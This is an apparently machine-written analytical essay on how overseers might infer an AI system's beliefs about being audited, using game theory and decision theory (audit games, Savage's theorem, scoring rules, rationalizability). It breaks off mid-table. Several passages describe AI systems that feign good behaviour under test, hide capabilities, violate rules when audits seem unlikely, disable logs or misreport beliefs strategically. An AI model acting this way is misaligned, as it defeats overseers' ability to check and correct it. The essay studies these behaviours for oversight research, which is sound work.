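# What rationality assumptions reveal about an AI system's beliefs about its overseers

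## The question and a simple audit game

An overseer is a person or organisation that can check, correct or stop an AI system. A system that can reason about its own situation may hold beliefs about its overseers, such as that someone will read its code before release, that a person will step in and undo its work, or that its current task is a test. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A system might put the chance of a check at 2 per cent or at 90 per cent, and whether it follows a rule can depend on that number. Economists and game theorists have long studied what the assumption that people are rational implies about their probabilities. The question is how much of that work applies to an AI system's beliefs about its overseers.

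Overseers want these numbers because a system's good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how it behaves in general if it could tell that someone was watching. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, worry most about a system that feigns helpfulness during testing and turns adversarial once deployed, or one that hides its abilities in an evaluation. In each case, the system has a belief about its overseers. It knows it is in training, wants some outcome, and acts accordingly. Without that belief, it may have no strategy at all. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, the model deceives Alice, but probably by something close to reflex rather than strategy.

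The right fix for a fault also depends on what the AI system believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give the example of a medical AI that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be reluctant to burden the patient, and a developer would fix the two faults differently. Similarly, an AI system may skip a required safety step because it thinks nobody will look, in which case more visible checks should help. But if it expects a check and does not mind the consequences, making checks more visible probably won't help.

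### Two views of what a belief is

It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe any of this. On the as-if view, a system believes that an audit has a 30 per cent chance if it behaves as a rational agent would with that probability. Philosophers call this general position interpretationism, and *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) credits it to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) borrow the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps observers anticipate what bears may do as the climate changes, whatever goes on inside the bear. Similarly, the paper formally defines an AI belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the system's internal model of the world, where the model is a mathematical device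 for tracking behaviour and is not meant to describe the system's real architecture.

This view has the advantage of being testable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings. The settings were screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf (a game of hidden roles), and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. This is fairly good evidence that talk of belief is useful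 for strong models, at least in problems with two possible states. But the study did not test beliefs about a model's own overseers, about whom the model might have reasons to answer strategically.

The rival view is that beliefs are real internal states that cause behaviour, and that behaviour reveals them only in part. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this position, which they call mentalism, against the view that beliefs and preferences merely re-describe behaviour. Their main argument distinguishes the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices could be the only evidence about an agent's beliefs without being all there is to those beliefs. Dietrich and List do not equate mental states with brain states, so a mentalist about AI need not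 expect to find a belief stored in a particular part of a neural network.

Others tie belief to representation. On their view, believing a claim involves having some internal structure that stands for it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's judgement that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some version of this view. Finding a representation would still not settle whether the system has the belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that minds contain many kinds of representation, and that beliefs are the kind whose standard of correctness is truth. A network might, for example, represent "this is a test" because it is continuing a story about a test.

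Both views have problems. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions of interpretationism seem to imply that thermometers have beliefs. The other view has trouble with a case that Smith and colleagues think is conceivable, in which a system is well described in terms of beliefs and goals but has no easily accessible internal representation of them. For most of the questions below, the choice between the views matters less than one might expect, because both connect beliefs to choices through the same assumption of rationality. It does matter when two different probabilities fit everything a system does or would do. A strict behaviourist then concludes that there is nothing left to know, while a mentalist concludes that there may be a fact the overseers have failed to learn.

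### Rational does not mean accurate

An agent's subjective probability for a claim is its degree of confidence in that claim, whether or not the confidence matches the facts. Its prior is its probability before taking new information into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose an AI system starts with a prior of 0.1 that someone will audit its current task. It then notices a process copying its log files. It believes this happens in 90 per cent of audited tasks and 30 per cent of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a prior, gives a posterior of (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

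Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities, and a rational agent is one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Yamin and colleagues write the rule as

a(x) = argmax over a of Σ P_S(θ | x) · u(a, θ),

where x is what the agent has observed, θ ranges over the possible states of the world, u is utility and P_S is the agent's subjective posterior. The true probability, which they write P*, appears nowhere in the formula. Rationality is therefore a matter of fit between an agent's beliefs, its preferences and its choices. An agent can be badly wrong about the world in good faith and still choose flawlessly given what it believes.

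For overseers, the most important point about rationality is that it doesn't require accurate beliefs. A system audited on one task in a hundred may expect an audit every second time and behave impeccably, while a system audited on nearly every task may believe that nobody checks its work. Both can be perfectly rational. Bellot and colleagues say there is in principle no reason to expect an AI's internal model to match reality. When they want to link the two, they add a separate assumption called grounding. Under this assumption, the system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the actual effects in the environment where researchers observe it.

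Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is far stronger than everyone knowing it. For example, an overseer may know that an AI system is rational without the system knowing that the overseer knows. A quantity is identified when the data and assumptions determine its value uniquely, and partially identified when they only narrow it to a set of values.

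### The audit game

In game theory, an inspection game models an inspector with limited resources who checks whether an inspectee is meeting obligations it has an incentive to violate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists tax auditing and fare evasion among the field's later applications.

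A very small version is enough here. An AI system chooses whether to comply with a rule or violate it, and an overseer chooses whether to audit. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. An audit always finds a violation if there is one. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI complies** | AI 0, overseer −1 | AI 0, overseer 0 |
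| **AI violates** | AI −4, overseer −1 | AI 1, overseer −10 |

The overseer loses 1 if it audits and 10 if it misses a violation. The preferences form a cycle, as von Stengel describes for games of this type. If the system complies, the overseer would rather not audit, but if the overseer never audits, the system would rather violate. If the system violates, the overseer would rather audit, and then the system would rather comply. For any pair of fixed actions, one side would rather switch, so each side's best action depends on what it expects the other to do.

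Let p be the AI system's subjective probability that the overseer audits. Complying gives the system 0 whatever happens. Violating gives it 1 with probability 1 − p and −4 with probability p, for an expected utility of

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−4) = 1 − 5p.

This is above zero exactly when p is below 0.2. More generally, if a violation gains g without an audit and loses l with one, the system violates when p < g/(g + l), which is 0.2 here. At p = 0.2 the system is indifferent, and we can assume it complies. The system that noticed its log files would have violated at its prior of 0.1 and complied at its posterior of 0.25, with no change in its preferences. The overseer loses 1 whenever it audits and 10 if the system violates without an audit, so it audits when it thinks the probability of a violation is above 0.1.

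*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI training. It starts from Gary Becker's 1968 proposal that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In its model, a "solver" receives r_A if it answers properly or escapes audit, and r_M if an auditor catches it misbehaving. Misbehaving also earns a bonus Ω, whether or not the solver is caught. The solver's incentive to behave is therefore p_audit · (r_A − r_M) − Ω. With r_A = 0, r_M = −5 and Ω = 1, this becomes 5p_audit − 1, which gives the same threshold of 0.2.

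In that model, though, p_audit is the actual audit rate, whereas p in the audit game is the system's own estimate. The solver in that model is a neural network that training pushes towards whatever earns more reward, and Agarwal and colleagues say they use the language of incentives only in this sense, without assuming that the model consciously reasons about rewards. Training could therefore produce a system that complies because audits were frequent in the past but has no opinion about audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game a decision rule, also distinguishes between actual and believed audit rates. When the inspector commits to an audit rate that everyone can observe, the actual rate deters people, but when inspection is hidden, they respond to the rate they believe in. The paper assumes that the believed rate is no higher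 than the true one, but rationality alone doesn't rule out an estimate that is too high or too low.

Overseers also cannot set p by announcement unless the system believes them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told language models that someone was observing their reasoning, then counted how often the models admitted to using hints planted in their instructions. The rate was 21.8 per cent, 1.1 percentage points higher than without the notice, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models may not have believed the notice, or they may have believed it but had nothing at stake. It is hard to tell which from an experiment that varies only what the models are told and observes what they do.

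### What compliance shows

Suppose the overseer watches the AI system comply. If the system is rational and the payoffs are those in the table, the overseer can infer only that p is between 0.2 and 1. Watching the system comply a thousand more times in the same game, with the same beliefs, would not narrow this range. A violation would be more informative, because it would put p between 0 and 0.2.

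The width of the range matters when the payoffs change. Systems with p = 0.3 and p = 0.9 both comply in this game. But if the gain from an unaudited violation rises from 1 to 4, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the system with p = 0.3 violates while the other still complies.

Even the bound of 0.2 depends on the overseer knowing what the system wants. If being caught costs the system only 1, compliance implies that p is at least 0.5. If being caught costs it 99, compliance implies only that p is at least 0.01. If the system gains nothing from violating, it complies at every value of p, so its compliance gives no information about p. Overseers hope to have this last kind of system, but they cannot tell it apart, from its behavior in this game, from a system that would like to violate but expects to be caught.

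Smith and colleagues explain the general difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of these can often guess the third. An animal's desires are reasonably clear (food, safety, mates), so observers can infer its beliefs from its actions. Researchers are unsure of a language model's desires as well as its beliefs, which makes attributing beliefs to it "very underdetermined", as Smith and colleagues put it.

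The bound also assumes that audits never miss a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8, so any given fault has a 0.32 chance of being found. If the AI system thinks an audit finds a violation with probability d, its expected utility from violating becomes 1 − 5pd, and compliance shows only that the product pd is at least 0.2. If d = 0.8, then p is at least 0.25. An overseer who does not know what the system believes about d cannot tell whether it expects frequent, careless audits or rare, thorough ones.

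Stronger assumptions might turn this loose bound into an estimate. Four are worth examining:

- **Rationality.** The system maximises expected utility by its own probabilities and preferences. The bound of 0.2 already uses this assumption in a single choice, and a richer set of choices might yield more.
- **Common knowledge of rationality.** The system then has to regard the overseer as someone who audits for good reasons, and who regards the system in the same way. This might rule out some values of p.
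- **A common prior.** The system and its overseers began from the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different things. Overseers could then reason from their own probabilities towards the system's. The assumption is contentious even for people: Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, argue that the usual justifications for a model that all players know in common do not warrant assuming that the players have a prior at all.
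- **Inferred preferences.** Overseers estimate g and l from the system's behaviour instead of stipulating them. The obvious worry is a circle, since a choice that reveals what an agent wants generally does so only to someone who knows what the agent believed when it chose.

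## What a single rational agent's choices reveal about its probabilities

One choice in the audit game gave the overseer a bound on p only because the overseer already knew the payoffs. Watching many different choices ought to reveal more, and the best-known result on how much more is in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to work out an agent's utilities from its choices among gambles with known odds. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from the agent's preferences.

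### Savage's theorem

In Savage's framework, a state settles everything the agent is uncertain about, a consequence is anything that can happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. For example, violating the rule is the act that brings a penalty in states with an audit and a gain in states without one. The theorem requires the agent's complete ranking of all acts, including those nobody would ever offer, such as one that penalises the system only when there is no audit. No overseer will have such a ranking, so the theorem describes a best case.

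Savage requires the ranking to satisfy seven postulates. Five of them carry most of the meaning:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to how the agent ranks the two acts. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it also prefers it conditional on any event, except for events that make no difference to its choices. Savage called those events null.
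- If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would still do so with a different prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between everything.

The other two are more technical. One requires that the states can be split into pieces so small that changing the consequence in any one of them never overturns a strict preference. The other matters only when there are infinitely many consequences. The audit game has just two states, too few to split this finely, but an overseer can add more by including a long series of coin tosses in the description.

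If the ranking satisfies the postulates, there is a utility function u and a probability function p such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) · u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The probabilities are unique outright.

In practice, the overseer can estimate p, the AI system's probability of an audit, by offering it a choice between two bets with the same prize. The audit bet wins if an audit happens, and the ticket bet wins if a fair draw from 100 tickets picks one of the first n. If the system takes the audit bet when n is 29 and the ticket bet when n is 31, then p is about 0.3. This is far more precise than the bound from compliance alone, and the overseer doesn't need to know what the system gains from a violation or loses from getting caught.

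### The same choices with other probabilities

Savage's formula gives each consequence the same utility in every state, which the postulates do not guarantee. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probabilities are unique only under this implicit assumption. If the worth of an outcome can vary with the state, which economists call state-dependent utility, a great many other probabilities fit the same ranking.

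The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let u_A be the utility an act brings if there is an audit, and u_N the utility it brings if there is none. The system values the act at p · u_A + (1 − p) · u_N. Now choose any positive number k, multiply every utility in the audit state by k, and divide the probability of an audit by k. The two probabilities no longer add up to 1, so divide both by their sum, which gives a new audit probability of

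p′ = (p/k) / (p/k + 1 − p).

With the new probability and the new utilities, the value of the act is

p′ · k · u_A + (1 − p′) · u_N = (p · u_A + (1 − p) · u_N) / (p/k + 1 − p).

This is the old value divided by a number that is the same for every act, so the ranking of acts does not change. Since k can be any positive number, p′ can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

In the audit game, the starting values are p = 0.3, a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. With k = 27/7, the audit probability becomes 0.1 and the loss becomes 108/7, while the gain stays at 1. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can multiply both new payoffs by 7/9 to make the comparison easier. The table also includes a version with an audit probability of 0.5.

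| Audit probability | Gain if not audited | Loss if audited | Value of violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 7/9 | 12 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 |

In each row, the probability of going unaudited times the gain is 0.7, and the probability of an audit times the loss is 1.2. The system's choices can reveal the ratio between these two products, but not the probability and utility that make up each one. For example, if an overseer offered to waive the penalty with some known probability, all three systems would be indifferent between violating and complying when the chance that the penalty applies is 7/12.

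Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, concludes that any preferences satisfying Savage's postulates fit any prior that gives every state a positive probability. One could even describe all of Savage's agents, however differently they behave, as sharing a prior that makes every state equally likely. But choices do reveal a good deal about desires. Rescaling an agent's utilities within a state changes how much that state counts, but not how the agent ranks outcomes there or how averse it is to risk there.

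The third and fourth postulates don't prevent this, because they require only that the agent rank consequences and bets consistently across states, not that a consequence be worth the same *amount* in each. A stricter postulate about acts wouldn't help either, because the missing condition is, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane put it in 1995, "ineffable" in Savage's language of preferences over acts. They had already written about the problem in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities, and Baccelli counts their work on it as classic.

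The problem is easier to see with two kinds of prize. Suppose that audits tie up computers, so an hour of computing time is worth three times as much money when there is an audit as when there isn't. An overseer who runs the ticket test with money gets p = 0.3, while one who runs it with computing time gets odds three times as high, or p of about 0.56. The choices in each test satisfy every postulate, and the overseer can't tell from them which prize, if either, is worth the same in both states.

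Since every row of the table predicts the same choices, overseers who only want to predict choices of that kind don't need to know which row is true. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) makes this point about a woman buying insurance, and adds that the distinction does matter for predicting her behaviour in other contexts. For overseers, the obvious other context is a change in the audit rate. Suppose they commit to auditing 15 per cent of tasks and the system believes them. The system with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 now values violating at 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, so it violates. The system with a gain of 7/9 and a loss of 12 values violating at about −1.14, so it complies, even though the two systems' earlier choices were the same.

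### Caring about being watched

The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage. He described a man whose beloved wife has to undergo a dangerous operation. The man's bets on her survival are a poor guide to his beliefs, because money may mean much less to him if she dies. Savage called the problem serious but, as Tsakas reports, told Aumann "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

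*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes four ways in which the husband, Mr. Smith, might react to his wife's death. If he would become more cautious with money, his bets violate Savage's fourth postulate. If he would turn ascetic and prefer less money to more, they violate the third. An observer with enough data would notice both violations. The other two reactions could mislead the observer because his bets would still satisfy every postulate. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks the operation has an even chance of success, but would enjoy money half as much if his wife died. He then bets as if the chance of success were 2/3. If he would stop caring about money after her death, he bets as if she were certain to survive.

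An AI system could easily be in Mr. Smith's position with respect to audits. Suppose it expects any audit to end in its replacement, whatever it has done. Violating a rule then makes it no worse off if it is audited, so it violates the rule even if it thinks an audit is 90 per cent likely. Savage's method would assign the system a probability of 0 for an audit. Conversely, a system that has learned to care about results mainly when somebody looks at them would bet heavily on audits and comply carefully. An overseer would probably greatly overestimate how often that system expects to be watched.

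If the system dislikes audits by a fixed amount, regardless of what else happens, this lowers the value of complying and violating equally, so it doesn't change which one the system prefers. Tsakas notes that the system's beliefs can still be identified in this case. Identifying them becomes a problem when an audit changes how much *other* things matter to the system.

According to Baccelli, choices among acts establish almost nothing about an agent's probabilities if we assume nothing about worth across states. An agent that cares what happens to it in some state must give that state a probability above zero, and one that doesn't care must give it a probability below 1. In the audit game, a system that would give something up to avoid a penalty shows that it thinks an audit is possible.

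The system may also think that its own behaviour affects whether there is an audit, for example because a violation leaves suspicious traces. Complying brings 0 whether or not there is an audit, so if the system complies, we learn only about the probability of an audit *given a violation*. It might still think audits of compliant work are extremely rare. Such beliefs often lead an agent to violate Savage's postulates, but Baccelli shows that choices don't always reveal them, because the agent's influence can have a drawback that exactly offsets its benefit. In his example, an act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent who values payments at face value and gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 finds the act as good as a sure payment of 25. So does an agent who values payments at their square root and thinks that choosing the act changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and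 6/35.

### Scoring rules and outside stakes

The simplest repair is to use a prize that is worth the same to the agent in every state. The overseer would need independent grounds for believing that the prize meets this condition, because no choice among acts can confirm it. For people and small sums of money, common sense is often grounds enough. It is less clear what prize would work for an AI system. Training reward is a natural candidate, but an audit may lead developers to change what they reward, or to stop training the system.

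Tsakas describes mechanisms by Edi Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray that use very large prizes instead. The resulting estimates approach the agent's true beliefs as the payments grow, provided that the agent's utility in each state has a limit. The mechanisms require either enormous budgets or hypothetical payments, a drawback that Karni and Jaffray acknowledged.

A more common approach is to pay for accurate forecasts with a scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, the system reports a probability r that an audit will happen, and loses (1 − r)² if one does and r² if not. A system with probability p expects to lose

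p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = p, so the system does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

However, the calculation assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same in both states. If it is worth γ_A when there is an audit and γ_N when there is none, Tsakas's analysis implies that the best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = (p/(1 − p)) · (γ_A/γ_N).

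For the system in the table with p = 0.1 and a loss of 12, every unit counts 27/7 times as much in the audit state, so its best report is r = 0.3. The system with p = 0.3, for which units count equally in both states, also reports 0.3. The scoring rule can't distinguish them because choosing a report is just choosing an act from a menu, which only adds more data of the kind Savage already assumed we had. According to Tsakas, almost every standard method of eliciting beliefs shares this weakness, including the ticket test.

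A related problem arises even for an agent whose utility for money is the same in every state. An expert may already stand to gain or lose from the event, as an investor does when asked about the price of a stock she owns. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) compare three methods: lotteries like the ticket test, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay out if the event occurs. If the expert's utility is linear in money, all three give the true probability. If the expert has nonlinear utility but no other stakes in the event, the ticket test still works, but scoring rules and promissory notes work only in the limit, as the payments shrink towards zero. If the expert has both nonlinear utility and outside stakes, all three methods can give a distorted answer.

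Suppose a system's utility is the square root of the resources it holds, and it will have 16 units if there is no audit and none if there is one. A prize of 9 units would raise its utility from 0 to 3 if there is an audit, but only from 4 to 5 otherwise, so the prize is worth three times as much when there is an audit. If the system thinks the chance of an audit is 10 per cent, it will be indifferent between the audit bet and 25 tickets out of 100.

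Nearly every question about overseers involves outside stakes of this sort. An audit can affect whether the system stays in use, what resources it has and whether anyone retrains it. Overseers could ask instead about events the system has no reason to care about, but that would only show how well it forecasts those events and would not determine p.

### Hypothetical audit rates

If choices among acts can't reveal an agent's probabilities, another kind of preference might. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) ask the agent to rank outcomes that come with stated probabilities of the states. Their example is a football fan who can watch a match in the stadium or on television. Before hearing the forecast, he can say what he would do if the chance of rain were 15 per cent. They also ask him stranger questions, such as whether he would rather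 be in the stadium in the rain or at home in the sunshine. A consistency axiom connects these hypothetical preferences to his real ones. Roughly, if two acts differ in only one state, he must rank them the same way in both settings. Karni and Schmeidler prove that only one probability function fits, as long as the agent prefers some outcomes to others in every state. They developed the approach further with Karl Vind in 1983.

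In the audit game, the overseer would ask the system what known audit rate would make it indifferent between complying and violating. A system with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 should answer 0.2, and one with a gain of 7/9 and a loss of 12 should answer about 0.06. These answers give the ratio of loss to gain, which is 4 for the first system and about 15.4 for the second. The overseer already knows from real choices that the expected loss is 12/7 times the expected gain. Dividing 12/7 by the ratio of loss to gain gives the odds of an audit, which are 3/7 for the first system and 1/9 for the second, so p is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

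This is the right kind of information, but the system has to supply it truthfully. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine real situations that involve some of the choices they ask about. A language model can easily answer any number of hypothetical questions, but a system that wants to hide its willingness to violate can answer them however it likes. The overseer could make the choice real by publicly fixing the audit rate. This would avoid relying on hypothetical answers only if the system believed the announcement, but the system would then no longer be using the probability the overseer wanted to measure. The overseer would have to assume that the system's utilities stayed the same when its probability changed.

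Some economists prefer to study how agents try to influence events. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, revealing which risks he prefers to run. Similarly, a system that spends effort on disabling a log shows that it would prefer not to be audited. Jacques Drèze began this line of work in 1961, and Karni's later papers combine it with information that agents receive before choosing. However, the effort itself has a disutility that the observer can't see. Baccelli's square-root example shows that this unseen disutility can completely hide the agent's influence, leaving the observer with no more information than in Savage's original setup.

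Baccelli argued in his 2015 paper that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. If he is right, overseers can't expect to work out p from behaviour alone, however much of it they record.

### Asking about something else

Tsakas proposes a newer repair that uses ordinary bets, but on a second event that he calls a proxy. In his example, a woman's paralysed husband may recover, and he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares whether he got the drug or a placebo, so bets on the drug avoid the original problem. Suppose these bets show that she would give the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovered and 0.4 if he did not. To be consistent with the 50 per cent chance of getting the drug, her overall probability that he recovers must be 0.25. It follows that her probability that he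 recovers on the placebo is 0.1, which is the belief she would have had about his recovery without the trial.

A version for the audit game might use two teams, Red and Blue, who take turns to be on duty. A fair coin toss decides which team it is, and the system doesn't see the result but thinks that Red audits more often. The overseer offers bets on which team is on duty that count only if an audit happens, and other bets that count only if it does not. Whatever an audit does to the worth of a prize, it affects both sides of a given bet equally and cancels out. Suppose the system gives Red a probability of 0.85 if there is an audit and 0.35 if there is none. Since the overall probability of Red is 0.5,

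0.85p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.5,

and p = 0.3. If the answers were 0.95 and 0.45, p would be 0.1. The method therefore tells apart two systems that the scoring rule could not.

This inference requires several assumptions. If an audit happens, the system must not care which team carries it out. That assumption would fail if Blue were more lenient. The system must also think that the choice of team is related to whether there is an audit, or its answers would be consistent with every value of p. It must believe the coin is fair. If it secretly thinks Red is on duty 55 per cent of the time, answers of 0.85 and 0.35 mean that p is 0.4, and the overseer's estimate of p will be wrong by 0.1. Finally, something must still matter to the system once an audit happens, or it has no reason to bet carefully on what happens in that case.

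Tsakas acknowledges that most of these assumptions can't be tested with choice data. He argues that people can pick a proxy for which the assumptions are plausible, much as economists pick an instrumental variable (a variable that affects an outcome only through the cause they want to study). This seems reasonable for a human patient's wife, about whom we know a lot. For an AI system, I expect the assumption about the coin to be the weakest, since a system that suspects it is being tested may also distrust the coin.

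Researchers who study language models mostly ask the model directly for its probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do this in medical diagnosis because, as they note, the same choice fits different losses under different probabilities. They ask for the probability of a disease separately from the diagnosis, treat the answer as the model's belief, and then estimate how much worse the model considers a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking directly is riskier when the question is whether someone will audit the model, because the model may well have a stake in that, whereas it has no obvious stake in whether a fictional patient is ill.

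### Do the probabilities belong to the agent?

Suppose an overseer settles how much outcomes are worth in each state, so that only one probability function fits Savage's formula. Philosophers still disagree about whether the agent really has those probabilities. The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility with them.

Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that other descriptions are available even then, if we give up the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, we could replace every probability p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. The system with p = 0.3 then believes in an audit to degree 3.7 and in no audit to degree 7.3. Suppose it evaluates acts by subtracting 1 from each degree of belief, multiplying by the utility and adding up the results. Violating then gets 6.3 × 1 − 2.7 × 4 = −4.5 instead of −0.5. Every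 act's value is nine times what it was, so the system makes the same choices, but its degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability. Zynda concluded that an agent we can represent as having probabilities need not have them, unless we treat talk of belief as only a way of describing preferences or have another reason, such as simplicity, to favour the usual description.

In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg went further, arguing that representation theorems neither establish what degrees of belief are nor justify requiring people to maximise expected utility. A defender of the as-if view can accept much of this. By contrast, Tsakas assumes that an actual belief exists but is hard to observe, though he says his method also works without that assumption.

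Zynda's alternative is fairly harmless for overseers. It predicts the same behaviour as the standard description under any audit rate, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Rescaled utilities are a practical problem on either view of belief, because the systems they describe behave differently as soon as a believable announcement changes the audit rate.

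## What common knowledge of rationality adds

Savage's theorem treats an audit like the weather, as something that happens or doesn't. But an overseer decides whether to audit, normally for reasons. If the AI system knows what the overseer wants and knows that the overseer is rational, some values of p, the probability it assigns to an audit, might no longer make sense. The system may also know that the overseer is reasoning about it in the same way.

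Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far this kind of reasoning goes. Bernheim assumes that players treat each other's choices as uncertain events and that it is common knowledge that everyone obeys Savage's axioms. He also assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge. For now, we assume the same about the payoffs in the audit game, which gives the overseer knowledge that could not have come from the system's choices among acts alone.

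### Removing actions round by round

A best reply to a belief is an action with the highest expected utility given that belief. The first round of reasoning removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other player, since a rational player never takes such an action. The next round removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other player's *remaining* actions, since a rational player who knows that the other is rational never takes one of these either. The rounds continue until one removes nothing, and the actions left are rationalizable.

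Each round of elimination requires one more layer of knowledge. *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (Tan and Werlang, 1988) shows that a rational player who knows that everyone is rational chooses an action that survives two rounds. If the player also knows that everyone knows this, the action survives three rounds, and so on. With common knowledge of rationality, the action survives every round.

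With two players, the rounds can be carried out without calculating beliefs because, as Bernheim notes, removing actions that are never a best reply is the same as removing strictly dominated ones. An action is strictly dominated if another action, or a random mixture of actions, does better whatever the other player does.

Tan and Werlang also prove a converse, that for every action that survives, some complete set of beliefs makes it a best reply and is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. The assumption therefore restricts players to rationalizable actions "but no more". A player can divide its probability among the other player's surviving actions in any way, since for each action there are consistent beliefs that would lead the other player to take it.

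With three or more players, the result also depends on whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) gives an example in which a third player can bet on either of the first player's two actions, for a prize of 1, or take an option that pays 0.7 if the other two players match. If the third player is sure that they will match, and thinks each way of matching equally likely, the 0.7 option is best, because each bet has an expected payoff of 0.5. If the third player must treat the two choices as independent, the option is never best. Bernheim requires independence because players who choose separately can't affect each other. An AI system with several overseers could reasonably think that they coordinate, so the weaker version, which allows correlated beliefs, seems safer to apply. With one overseer,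 the two versions are the same.

### Four types in the audit game

In the audit game, the first round removes no actions, because each of the system's actions is a best reply on one side of its threshold of 0.2, and each of the overseer's is a best reply on one side of its threshold of 0.1. All four actions are therefore rationalizable, and further layers of knowledge rule out nothing more. The system faces the same restrictions whether it ignores the overseer's beliefs or reasons about them at any depth.

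Bernheim justifies actions like these with a cycle of conjectures. The system might comply because it expects an audit. It might expect an audit because it thinks the overseer expects a violation. It might think so because it believes the overseer thinks the system expects no audit. In the system's view, the overseer would explain that expectation by the system's belief that the overseer expects compliance. The cycle then returns to compliance, and the same reasons can repeat forever.

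Writing down a complete model helps ensure that such a story is consistent. A belief hierarchy consists of an agent's beliefs about the facts, about others' beliefs, about others' beliefs about beliefs, and so on. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) describes these hierarchies using types. Each type of a player has an action, a set of payoffs, and probabilities for the other player's types. Because the other player's types have probabilities of their own, the whole hierarchy follows from this description.

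Suppose there are two types of AI system, bold and wary, and two types of overseer, suspicious and trusting. Every type has the payoffs from the original game.

| Type | Probabilities for the other side | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold AI** | suspicious 0.05, trusting 0.95 | violates |
| **Wary AI** | suspicious 0.9, trusting 0.1 | complies |
| **Suspicious overseer** | bold 1, wary 0 | audits |
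| **Trusting overseer** | bold 0, wary 1 | does not audit |

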